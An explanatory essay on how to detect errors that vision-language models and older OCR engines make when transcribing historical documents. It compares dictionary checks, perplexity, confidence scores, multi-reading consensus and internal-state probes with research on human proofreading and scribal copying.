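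Dictionary checks can still rank older systems well. In *Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material*, Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues (2022) tested 34 versions of a handwriting recogniser on Latin manuscripts from the circle of the sixteenth-century Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger. They ranked the versions by true CER and by the share of output words that appeared in a large collection of Latin text. The rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings) on three test sets.

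However, all 34 versions had the same design and differed mainly in their training data, with CERs from about 3% to 39%. A poorly trained recogniser of this kind probably writes many more non-words, which lowers its dictionary share. The result doesn't show that the same measure can compare an older engine with a VLM.

### An example with 10,000 words

In this hypothetical example, three systems each transcribe 10,000 words. System A misreads 300, and 70% of its errors are non-words. System B misreads 100, and 20% of its errors are non-words. System C also misreads 100, but 60% of its errors are non-words. The dictionary lacks 2% of the correctly transcribed words, mostly names.

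| System | Errors | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 210 | 90 | 194 | 52% |
| B | 100 | 20 | 80 | 198 | 9% |
| C | 100 | 60 | 40 | 198 | 23% |

B makes a third as many errors as A. But once someone has corrected every flagged error, A's text has 90 errors left and B's has 80, so most of B's advantage is gone. Each error found also takes more checking with B, because only one flag in 11 marks an error, compared with about one in two for A.

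The number of flags is also a poor guide to how many errors remain. With system A, seven of every ten errors are flagged. An archive that applied this ratio to system B's flags would estimate 29 errors instead of 100.

System C shows how much the result depends on the share of real-word errors. B's share of 80% is near the top of the range measured for VLMs, while C's 40% is closer to the VLM results for German, French and Arabic. C leaves less than half as many hidden errors as A. A dictionary becomes less useful as this share rises, but a sufficiently accurate VLM can still leave fewer hidden errors than an older engine.

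### Checks that use context

A program can catch some real-word errors by checking the surrounding words. Context-sensitive spelling checkers have done this since the 1990s, for example by testing whether "piece" or "peace" fits a sentence better. Ströbel and colleagues describe a 2019 OCR error detector that used the frequencies of letter sequences and word sequences. Its F-score was 79% on books and 70% on periodicals. These figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how many real-word errors it caught. They also predate the use of VLMs for OCR.

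Developers still use text-only checks on a large scale. *Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on a large collection of training text for language models, describes OCRerrcr (the misspelling is deliberate), a program that marks individual tokens as likely errors. It is a 400-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 documents in which people had labelled the OCR errors.

Context checks look for words that fit badly in their sentence. This is a particular problem with VLMs, because a VLM has already used the sentence to choose its words. A checker might flag "country clerk" and suggest "county clerk", but it is unlikely to flag "country club", even if the printed words are "county clerk".

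### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is under a language model. For a text of *N* words, it is:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{H}, \quad H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log_2 P(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 100, the text's perplexity is 100. Garbled words have very low probabilities and raise the perplexity, so a low perplexity suggests clean text.

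In the tests by Ströbel and colleagues, perplexity from a model of five-word sequences had a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.78 with true CER. A variant based on BERT, a neural model that predicts each hidden word from the words on both sides, reached 0.90 to 0.98. This is about as good as the dictionary share and doesn't require a word list.

Suppose a 100-word page contains five old spellings, each with a probability of 1 in a million, while every other word has a probability of 1 in 100. A perfect transcription has a perplexity of 158. If a VLM modernises all five spellings and the modern forms also have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity falls to 100, which is a better score for a transcription with five errors.

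The Bayesian account predicts this reversal whenever a decoder misreads clear characters, because only its language prior can have made the wrong string more probable. A language model with a similar prior will also find that string more probable, so each such error will improve the perplexity score. Nobody seems to have measured how often perplexity misranks real pages in this way. Ströbel and colleagues also left open whether their BERT measure works on the German letters in the Bullinger collection, which have much less regular spelling than the Latin ones.

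Perplexity can also miss repetition loops. Most neural language models predict repeated text easily, so a page that ends in a long loop may have low perplexity. A simple search for repeated words would catch the loop, but not the modernised spellings.

### Confidence scores in older engines

Many older engines also report a confidence for each character. Springmann and colleagues explain why this helps find errors in the output of OCRopus, an engine that uses an LSTM. When two similar letters are both plausible at the same place in a word, the engine splits the score between them, so the letter it chooses has a lower confidence than a clearly recognised one. In a snippet from a 1668 edition of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, the two characters with the lowest confidence were both errors, and every character with a confidence above the average of 0.93 was correct.

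Average confidence can also predict the quality of a whole document. For one book from 1483, an average confidence of 98% corresponded to a character accuracy of 95.26% to 95.69%. The engine's confidence was too high, but consistently enough for the researchers to correct for it. Ströbel and colleagues mention a system from 2001 that used confidence scores to exempt 41% of documents from manual inspection.

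Even in older engines, the relation between these confidence scores and accuracy can differ from one document to the next, and a character that the engine leaves out has no score. But a real-word error can still get a low score, because the score depends heavily on the shapes of the letters. If a shape could be either "c" or "e", the score drops whether or not the result is a word.

### Can a VLM's own probabilities replace these signals?

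A VLM computes a probability for each token it writes, but this probability depends on the language prior as well as the image, so it is not a direct substitute for character confidence. In the table below, the image evidence favours "prbolem" by 1,000 to 1 in every case, as in the earlier example, and only the prior changes.

| Prior odds for "problem" | Probability the model gives to "problem" |
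|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 | 91% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The model assigns a wrong word a higher probability when the context favors that word more strongly, even if the page is the same. These probabilities may still be accurate on average if typos are as rare as the model predicts. But the errors will then fall mainly on rare names and odd spellings, and checking for low probabilities won't catch them.

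The image-gain measurements by Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that this happens in some models but not all. Gardella and colleagues leave open whether the VLMs showed measurable uncertainty when they invented text in the Uruguayan archive.

Measured detection rates are modest. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) describes a recogniser for Old Nepali manuscripts with a check that flagged a token when the second most likely candidate was almost as likely as the first. The check flagged 236 of 941 wrong tokens (25%) and missed the other 705. For 127 of the flagged tokens, the correct one was among the model's top three candidates, so the flags were useful for correction.

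Probabilities can be even less informative in related tasks. In *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026), a language model split the OCR text of printed mathematics reviews into separate documents. It made mistakes on 18 documents, and each of three probability measures was exactly 1.0 for at least 16 of them.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested several warning signals on values that GPT-4o extracted from invoices, such as dates and tax numbers. About a quarter of the values were wrong. The table gives each signal's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct value higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

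| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence that GPT-4o stated when asked | 0.692 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.705 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.744 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.880 |
| Classifier trained on a separate OCR engine's output | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on all signals | 0.928 |

The gap between 0.705 and 0.880 suggests that token probabilities contain more information than their average shows. One low-probability token can have little effect on the average for a long value, but the classifier also received the lowest probability and measures of how widely the model spread probability across possible tokens at each step. Part of the improvement may also come from the probabilities it received from a second extraction with a different prompt.

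Kumar concludes that the separate OCR engine gives a better signal than the token probabilities, but the test had only 267 values, too few to establish a difference of 0.016. The errors also include cases where the model read the invoice correctly but chose the wrong number, so the scores may differ for transcription.

Some systems use scores of this kind to decide which values need no human check. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a system for financial documents that automatically approves a value if its estimated probability of being correct is above a threshold. The system sets the threshold to keep the error rate among approved values below a chosen limit. Such limits generally hold only when new documents resemble those used to set the threshold, so the error rate could exceed the limit in a batch with unusual names.

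### Reading the same word five times

*Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) avoids token probabilities because the language prior influences them. Its program gives a VLM the original image of a word and four slightly shifted, cropped or resized copies. The program discards any output too long to fit in the image, then accepts the most common reading if at least half of the remaining outputs match it and the others don't differ too much. Otherwise, it withholds the word for a person or another system to check.

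They compared this with accepting words whose average token log-probability was above a threshold. Each method withheld between 4% and 11% of the 3,000 test images in IIIT5K, a dataset of single-word images. The table gives the mean CER of the remaining words.

| Model | All words | Probability threshold | Five readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 110.5% | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemma3 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
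| GLM-OCR | 6.3% | 4.4% | 4.0% |

For Gemma3, removing the least probable outputs didn't improve the rest at all. For GLM-OCR, the only OCR-specialised model of the three, the same filter worked almost as well as the five readings, which take about 4.5 times as long.

The method works best against runaway output. Among the words accepted from LLaVA-Phi3, the share with a CER of 200% or more was 1.96% with the threshold and 0.03% with this method. But such errors are easy to spot by their length. About 23% of the words the method accepted from LLaVA-Phi3 were still wrong, even though the readings had largely agreed.

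Shifting an image should expose errors that depend on where the letters fall on the grid of patches, like those that Zhuang and colleagues found in DeepSeek-OCR. It doesn't change the language prior, so a model that writes "problem" for a clearly printed "prbolem" will probably do so however the image is shifted. Readings from different models are more independent. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) reports that agreement among several VLMs identifies errors better than asking a VLM to judge the output, although models with similar priors may agree on the same wrong word.

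### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model's internal states may contain signs of an error that its output probabilities don't show. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) looks for these signs with probes, which are small classifiers that use the internal states to predict whether an answer is correct. The researchers trained one probe for each layer and combined the predictions of the five best by vote.

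The evaluation used four sets of questions about text in images and videos, including street scenes, charts and documents. The table shows how often each method made the right decision, either by accepting a correct answer or by withholding a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
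| Token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| VLM trained to judge answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Probes on internal states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The models made many mistakes on these questions, so withholding every answer would have been right about 55% of the time for Qwen. Token probability improved on that by about 12 points and the probes by about 20. The probes beat the best alternative by only 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. The published scores imply that the methods were tested on slightly different sets of answers, so differences this small are uncertain.

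On three of the four question sets, probes predicted wrong answers best from the model's middle layers rather than its final ones. We would expect this if a model represents conflicting evidence and then settles on one answer. But predicting that an answer is wrong doesn't show that the model still represents the right letters.

The probes also worked less well on unfamiliar material. Qwen's probes trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a set of questions about charts, maps and web pages, made the right decision only 53.7% of the time on the other three sets. Training on OCRBench v2, which covers many more kinds of text, raised this to 66.8%. An archive would therefore probably need labelled errors from its own kind of documents.

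In another test, the researchers covered text with white boxes, added noise, asked about text that wasn't there, or made the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Probes trained without these changes made the right decision 82.5% of the time on average. None of the changes produces a clearly printed but improbable word, so the result doesn't show whether a probe would detect that a model had transcribed "prbolem" as "problem". A probe might detect the error if the encoder kept the right letters and the decoder overrode them, but probably not if the encoder lost them. Running a probe on the altered pages of FaithC4 would test this directly.

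## Can human readers catch a plausible wrong word?

An archive that can't rely on automatic checks can ask people to read the transcriptions. But people also read partly by expectation, so they may overlook the errors that a language prior produces. Since the 1880s, psychologists have studied how expectation affects reading, mostly with ordinary text and errors they planted.

### Letters are easier to identify inside words

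When letters appear for about a twentieth of a second, people identify them better in a word than in a string such as "tjqpz". According to *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading*, James McKeen Cattell first observed this word superiority effect in Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig. The early experiments didn't show whether people saw the letters of words better or just guessed them better. Someone who makes out only the last four letters of "table" has a one in five chance of guessing the first, because five English words fit (cable, fable, gable, sable and table). Someone who makes out only the last four letters of "tjqpz" has a one in 26 chance.

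Reicher and Wheeler separately found a way around this problem in 1969 and 1970. *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research* (Jordan, Akkaya and colleagues, 2024) describes their method. After briefly showing "table", the experimenter asks whether the first letter was T or C. Both make a word, so knowing English doesn't favour either answer. After "tjqpz", the experimenter offers the same two letters, neither of which makes a word. People still do better with words, so at least part of the advantage seems to be in perception. The advantage was considerably larger when people could report any letter, so guessing adds to it.

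*Orthographic and feature-level contributions to letter identification* describes a more recent test of this kind. People were most accurate with words, less accurate with invented words, and least accurate with strings of consonants. The type of string affected accuracy much more than whether the two letters they chose between looked alike.

VLMs also read random letters less accurately than words, but the comparison is limited because the people in these experiments had only a fraction of a second to look. Someone checking a transcription can look at "tjqpz" for as long as necessary, and is more likely to miss an error by not realising that a word needs a second look.

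### Reading past a misspelling

A text that spread online in the early 2000s claimed that the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter for reading, as long as the first and last stay in place. Lee and colleagues compare this effect to the way VLMs rewrite words.

The claim is only partly true. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) had people read sentences with some neighbouring letters swapped. People read these sentences 11% more slowly, although readers often don't notice such misspellings, according to a web page by the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge. The slowdown depended heavily on where in the word the letters were swapped. A blog post by antmarakis, *jumbled letters*, gives the reading speeds as 255 words a minute for normal text, 227 with swaps in the middle of words, 189 at the end and 163 at the start.

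Grainger and Whitney proposed in 2004 that readers recognise a word partly by the relative order of its letters, rather than by the exact position of each. In a simple version, "problem" contains 21 ordered pairs of letters, such as p before r and p before o. "Prbolem" keeps 20 of them, because only the o and the b have changed order. A long word with thoroughly mixed letters keeps fewer, and the Cambridge page gives an example that is much harder to read, "rrceaesh at the Citonogin and Brian Scenecis Uint". Qwen3-VL-4B similarly restored short scrambled words more often than long ones.

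People can also change how they read. Rayner's participants were reading for meaning, and for that purpose "problem" is the right interpretation of "prbolem". Someone who has to copy the word exactly can go back and read it letter by letter. Telling Qwen3-VL-4B to copy exactly helped only partly.

### Working out what the writer meant

Roger Levy, Edward Gibson and other researchers explain such corrections with noisy-channel models of comprehension. A reader or listener receives a sentence that may contain a misprint, a slip of the tongue or a misperception, and works out which sentence was probably intended. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare state the rule as choosing the intended sentence *s*ᵢ that gives the highest value of:

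$$P(s_i) \times P(s_i \to s_p)$$

Here *s*ₚ is the sentence as perceived, and the second term is the probability that noise turned *s*ᵢ into *s*ₚ. The Bayesian account of VLM errors uses the same calculation. The slides pair "thirty thousand pigs" with "thirty sows and pigs", which sound so similar that a listener has to choose between them partly by which is more likely.

In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen tested how often people notice small errors. They tracked the eye movements of 51 students reading single-line sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the swing and landed on her feet". After each test sentence, they asked the students whether anything had been wrong with it.

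| Version | Students who said something was wrong |
|---|---|
| off the swing (correct) | 3.1% |
| off the the swing | 45.8% |
| off swing | 67.5% |
| off the swing swing | 90.2% |

The students knew that this question might follow, so people probably notice even fewer such errors in normal reading.

People miss a repeated "the" partly because their eyes skip one of the two, but students who looked directly at both still missed the error 34% of the time. Staub and colleagues suggest that readers mistake the repetition for a slip in their own eye movements, because the eyes often land on a "the" that the reader has already taken in. This happens less often with nouns.

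Their explanation is untested, but a simpler noisy-channel account doesn't fit the results well. The students found a missing "the" easier to notice than a repeated one, although Gibson and colleagues had argued that people should correct missing words more readily than extra ones, which would make a missing "the" harder to notice.

We also can't tell from a reader's behaviour where the missed errors are. Huang and Staub, in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, reviewed several such experiments and found that when people miss an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that they registered it. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* reports the same for verbs that don't agree with their subjects. An archive therefore couldn't find a proofreader's missed errors by looking for places where the proofreader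 hesitated.

### Looking for errors on purpose

Proofreaders find more errors than ordinary readers, but they too catch fewer errors when the wrong word is a real word. *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014) asked people to check sentences for spelling errors. A third of the sentences contained one. In the first experiment, the error was always a non-word, as in "The runners trained for the marathon on the trcak behind the high school." In the second, it was a real word, such as "trial" in place of "trail". People caught 89% of the non-word errors and 81% of the real-word errors.

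This gap of 8 points probably understates the problem with VLM errors. "Trial" makes no sense in a sentence about runners, and Schotter and colleagues chose real words that didn't fit their sentences. Their eye-tracking results suggest that people looked for that kind of mismatch. A word's predictability affected reading times more during proofreading than during normal reading, but only when the errors were real words. If a VLM has chosen a word because it suits the sentence, there is little or no mismatch to find.

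False alarms also matter when errors are rare. In the second experiment, people wrongly reported an error in 3% to 4% of the correct sentences. Suppose a transcription has 1,000 sentences, of which 20 contain a wrong word. At these rates, a proofreader would flag about 16 of the 20 and about 34 correct sentences, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false. The false flags are manageable if the proofreader can check them against the scan. Without it, changing those 34 sentences could add more errors than the proofreader removed.

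In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) used a longer text, a 14-page biography of Al Gore with 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 missing words. They gave three groups of students different instructions. The table shows the share of errors each group marked.

| Instruction | Misspellings | Repeated words | Missing words |
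|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83.1% | 47.9% | 51.8% |
| Find errors | 83.5% | 53.7% | 57.3% |
| Understand the text, and circle any errors you notice | 71.0% | 31.4% | 34.5% |

The last row is closest to how a historian might use a transcription, but its figures may be too high. Harris and Perfetti left out 14 of the 63 students in that group because those students circled nothing. Some may have noticed errors without marking them, but if we count all 14 as having found none, the figure for misspellings falls to about 55%.

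The researchers also varied how predictable each misspelled word was. For example, "systim" followed either "solar" or "cosmos". Students in the first group caught about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% of those in less predictable ones. The difference is modest, but these misspellings were all non-words, which are the easier kind to catch. Harris and Perfetti expected people to pay less attention if the errors were further apart, but they didn't test this. Their text had more than four errors per page, whereas a good VLM may make only one or two on a page of clean print.

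Knowing a text well can help or hurt proofreading. People find fewer errors in an essay they wrote 20 minutes earlier than in a stranger's essay. But they find more errors in a stranger's essay if they have first read a correct copy of it. The errors in these tests included real words, such as "like" for "life" in a sentence about student life. Harris and Perfetti point out that other experiments on familiar texts have given mixed results. Still, reading the scan before the transcription is much like reading the correct copy first, so the order may matter.

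### Scribes and the harder reading

People who copied books by hand also replaced unusual words with familiar ones. A scribe would typically read a few words and write them down from memory before looking back at the original, and could misremember a rare word as a common one. Scribes also made deliberate changes where they thought an earlier copyist had made a mistake. In the oldest manuscripts, the Gospel of Mark attributes a quotation near its beginning to "Isaiah the prophet", although part of it comes from Malachi. Most later manuscripts have "the prophets", which covers both.

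When manuscripts disagree, editors often prefer the harder reading. They reason that scribes more often turned hard readings into easy ones than the reverse. The New Testament scholar Johann Albrecht Bengel stated this rule in the eighteenth century.

The same reasoning applies when two OCR systems disagree about a word. Let *A* be the harder reading and *B* the easier one. If we assume that one of the two systems is right, the odds that *A* is on the page are:

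$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(A \to B)}{P(B \to A)}$$

The first ratio compares how often the two strings appear in print. The second compares how often one system would turn *A* into *B* with how often the other would turn *B* into *A*.

Suppose a VLM reads "Ancient" in an eighteenth-century book and Tesseract reads the same word as "Antient". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that "Ancient" is twice as common as "Antient" in such books, that the VLM modernises "Antient" 5% of the time, and that Tesseract misreads the "c" in "Ancient" as a "t" 0.1% of the time. The odds are then 25 to 1 that the printed word is "Antient", the harder reading.

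Now suppose that the VLM reads "create" and Tesseract reads "ereate". Suppose also that "ereate" is printed once for every 100,000 times that "create" is, that the VLM would correct it to "create" half the time, and that Tesseract misreads this "c" as an "e" 1% of the time. The odds are then 2,000 to 1 that the printed word is "create". The rule gives the wrong answer here, since a reading can be hard simply because it is a mistake.

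Editors face the same difficulty with handwritten copies. In Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, the apostles are "gentle" (*ēpioi*) among their readers in some manuscripts and "infants" (*nēpioi*) in others. "Infants" is the harder reading, but the word before it ends in "n", so a scribe could have produced it by accidentally writing that letter twice. Editors still disagree about which is original.

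Textual critics need rules such as preferring the harder reading because the author's own copy is usually lost. An archive normally still has the scan, so when two systems disagree, it can check the page instead of choosing the harder reading blindly. The rule is more useful to someone who has only the transcriptions.

### Who can catch which error?

No published experiment seems to have measured how many fluent VLM errors people catch, with or without the scan. The table below therefore gives predictions based on the information each person has.

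| On the page | In the transcription | Reader without the scan | Expert without the scan | Reader with the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| create | ereate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| create | delete | Only if the passage contradicts it | More likely, if they know the subject | Yes, if they compare the word |
| Peres | Perez | No | Only if they know of the person | Yes, if they check the last letter |
| prbolem | problem | No | No | Perhaps, but it is easy to read past |
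| Nothing legible | A plausible surname | No | Only if the name doesn't belong there | Yes, if they look at that spot |

Without the scan, a reader can judge only whether the text makes sense. They cannot tell whether a plausible name is what Gardella and colleagues call a hallucination, because that depends on what the image shows.

An expert in the period or the people involved has more to compare the text with. A historian of Uruguay might know that a certain officer was never posted to the town named in the transcription. But expertise also brings stronger expectations. A good Latinist without the manuscript might well prefer Gemini 3 Pro's more grammatical "eam" to the medieval scribe's "ea". Expertise also doesn't help with an ordinary witness who appears in only one document.

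A checker with the scan could in principle catch every error in the table, but someone who has just read "problem" in the transcription expects to see "problem" on the page. In the biography test, people overlooked more misspellings when the context suggested the word. The effect could be larger with a transcription, which supplies the word itself. A checker who couldn't have read a faint or smudged name unaided may also accept the model's version because the marks seem to fit it.

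Someone who transcribes the page before seeing the model's version avoids being influenced by it. The closest evidence comes from Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*. They planted errors while entering 20 data sheets into a computer, then asked 412 students to find and correct them by one of four methods. Students who typed in the data again and compared the two versions were substantially more accurate than those who checked by eye, read the data aloud alone, or read it aloud with a partner. However, retyping took longer. The result may not carry over fully to transcriptions, because a data sheet has little context to make a wrong entry look right.

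Suppose a VLM misreads 100 words out of 10,000. A checker who catches 81% of these errors leaves 19. Suppose a person instead transcribes the text independently and also misreads 100 words. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, only about one word will be wrong in both versions. Comparing the versions would then reveal about 200 disagreements to settle by looking at the scan. An archive that can't afford a second transcription of whole pages could limit it to names, dates and numbers.

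The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the person who settles the disagreements can settle them wrongly. When Barchard and colleagues looked at the errors that remained after double entry, they found that students had made the two versions match each other, sometimes by adding a new error. The researchers suggest having a different person settle the differences. Second, a person and a VLM can make some of the same errors, because both are biased toward common words. If both write "problem" for "prbolem", the versions agree and nobody looks at the page again.
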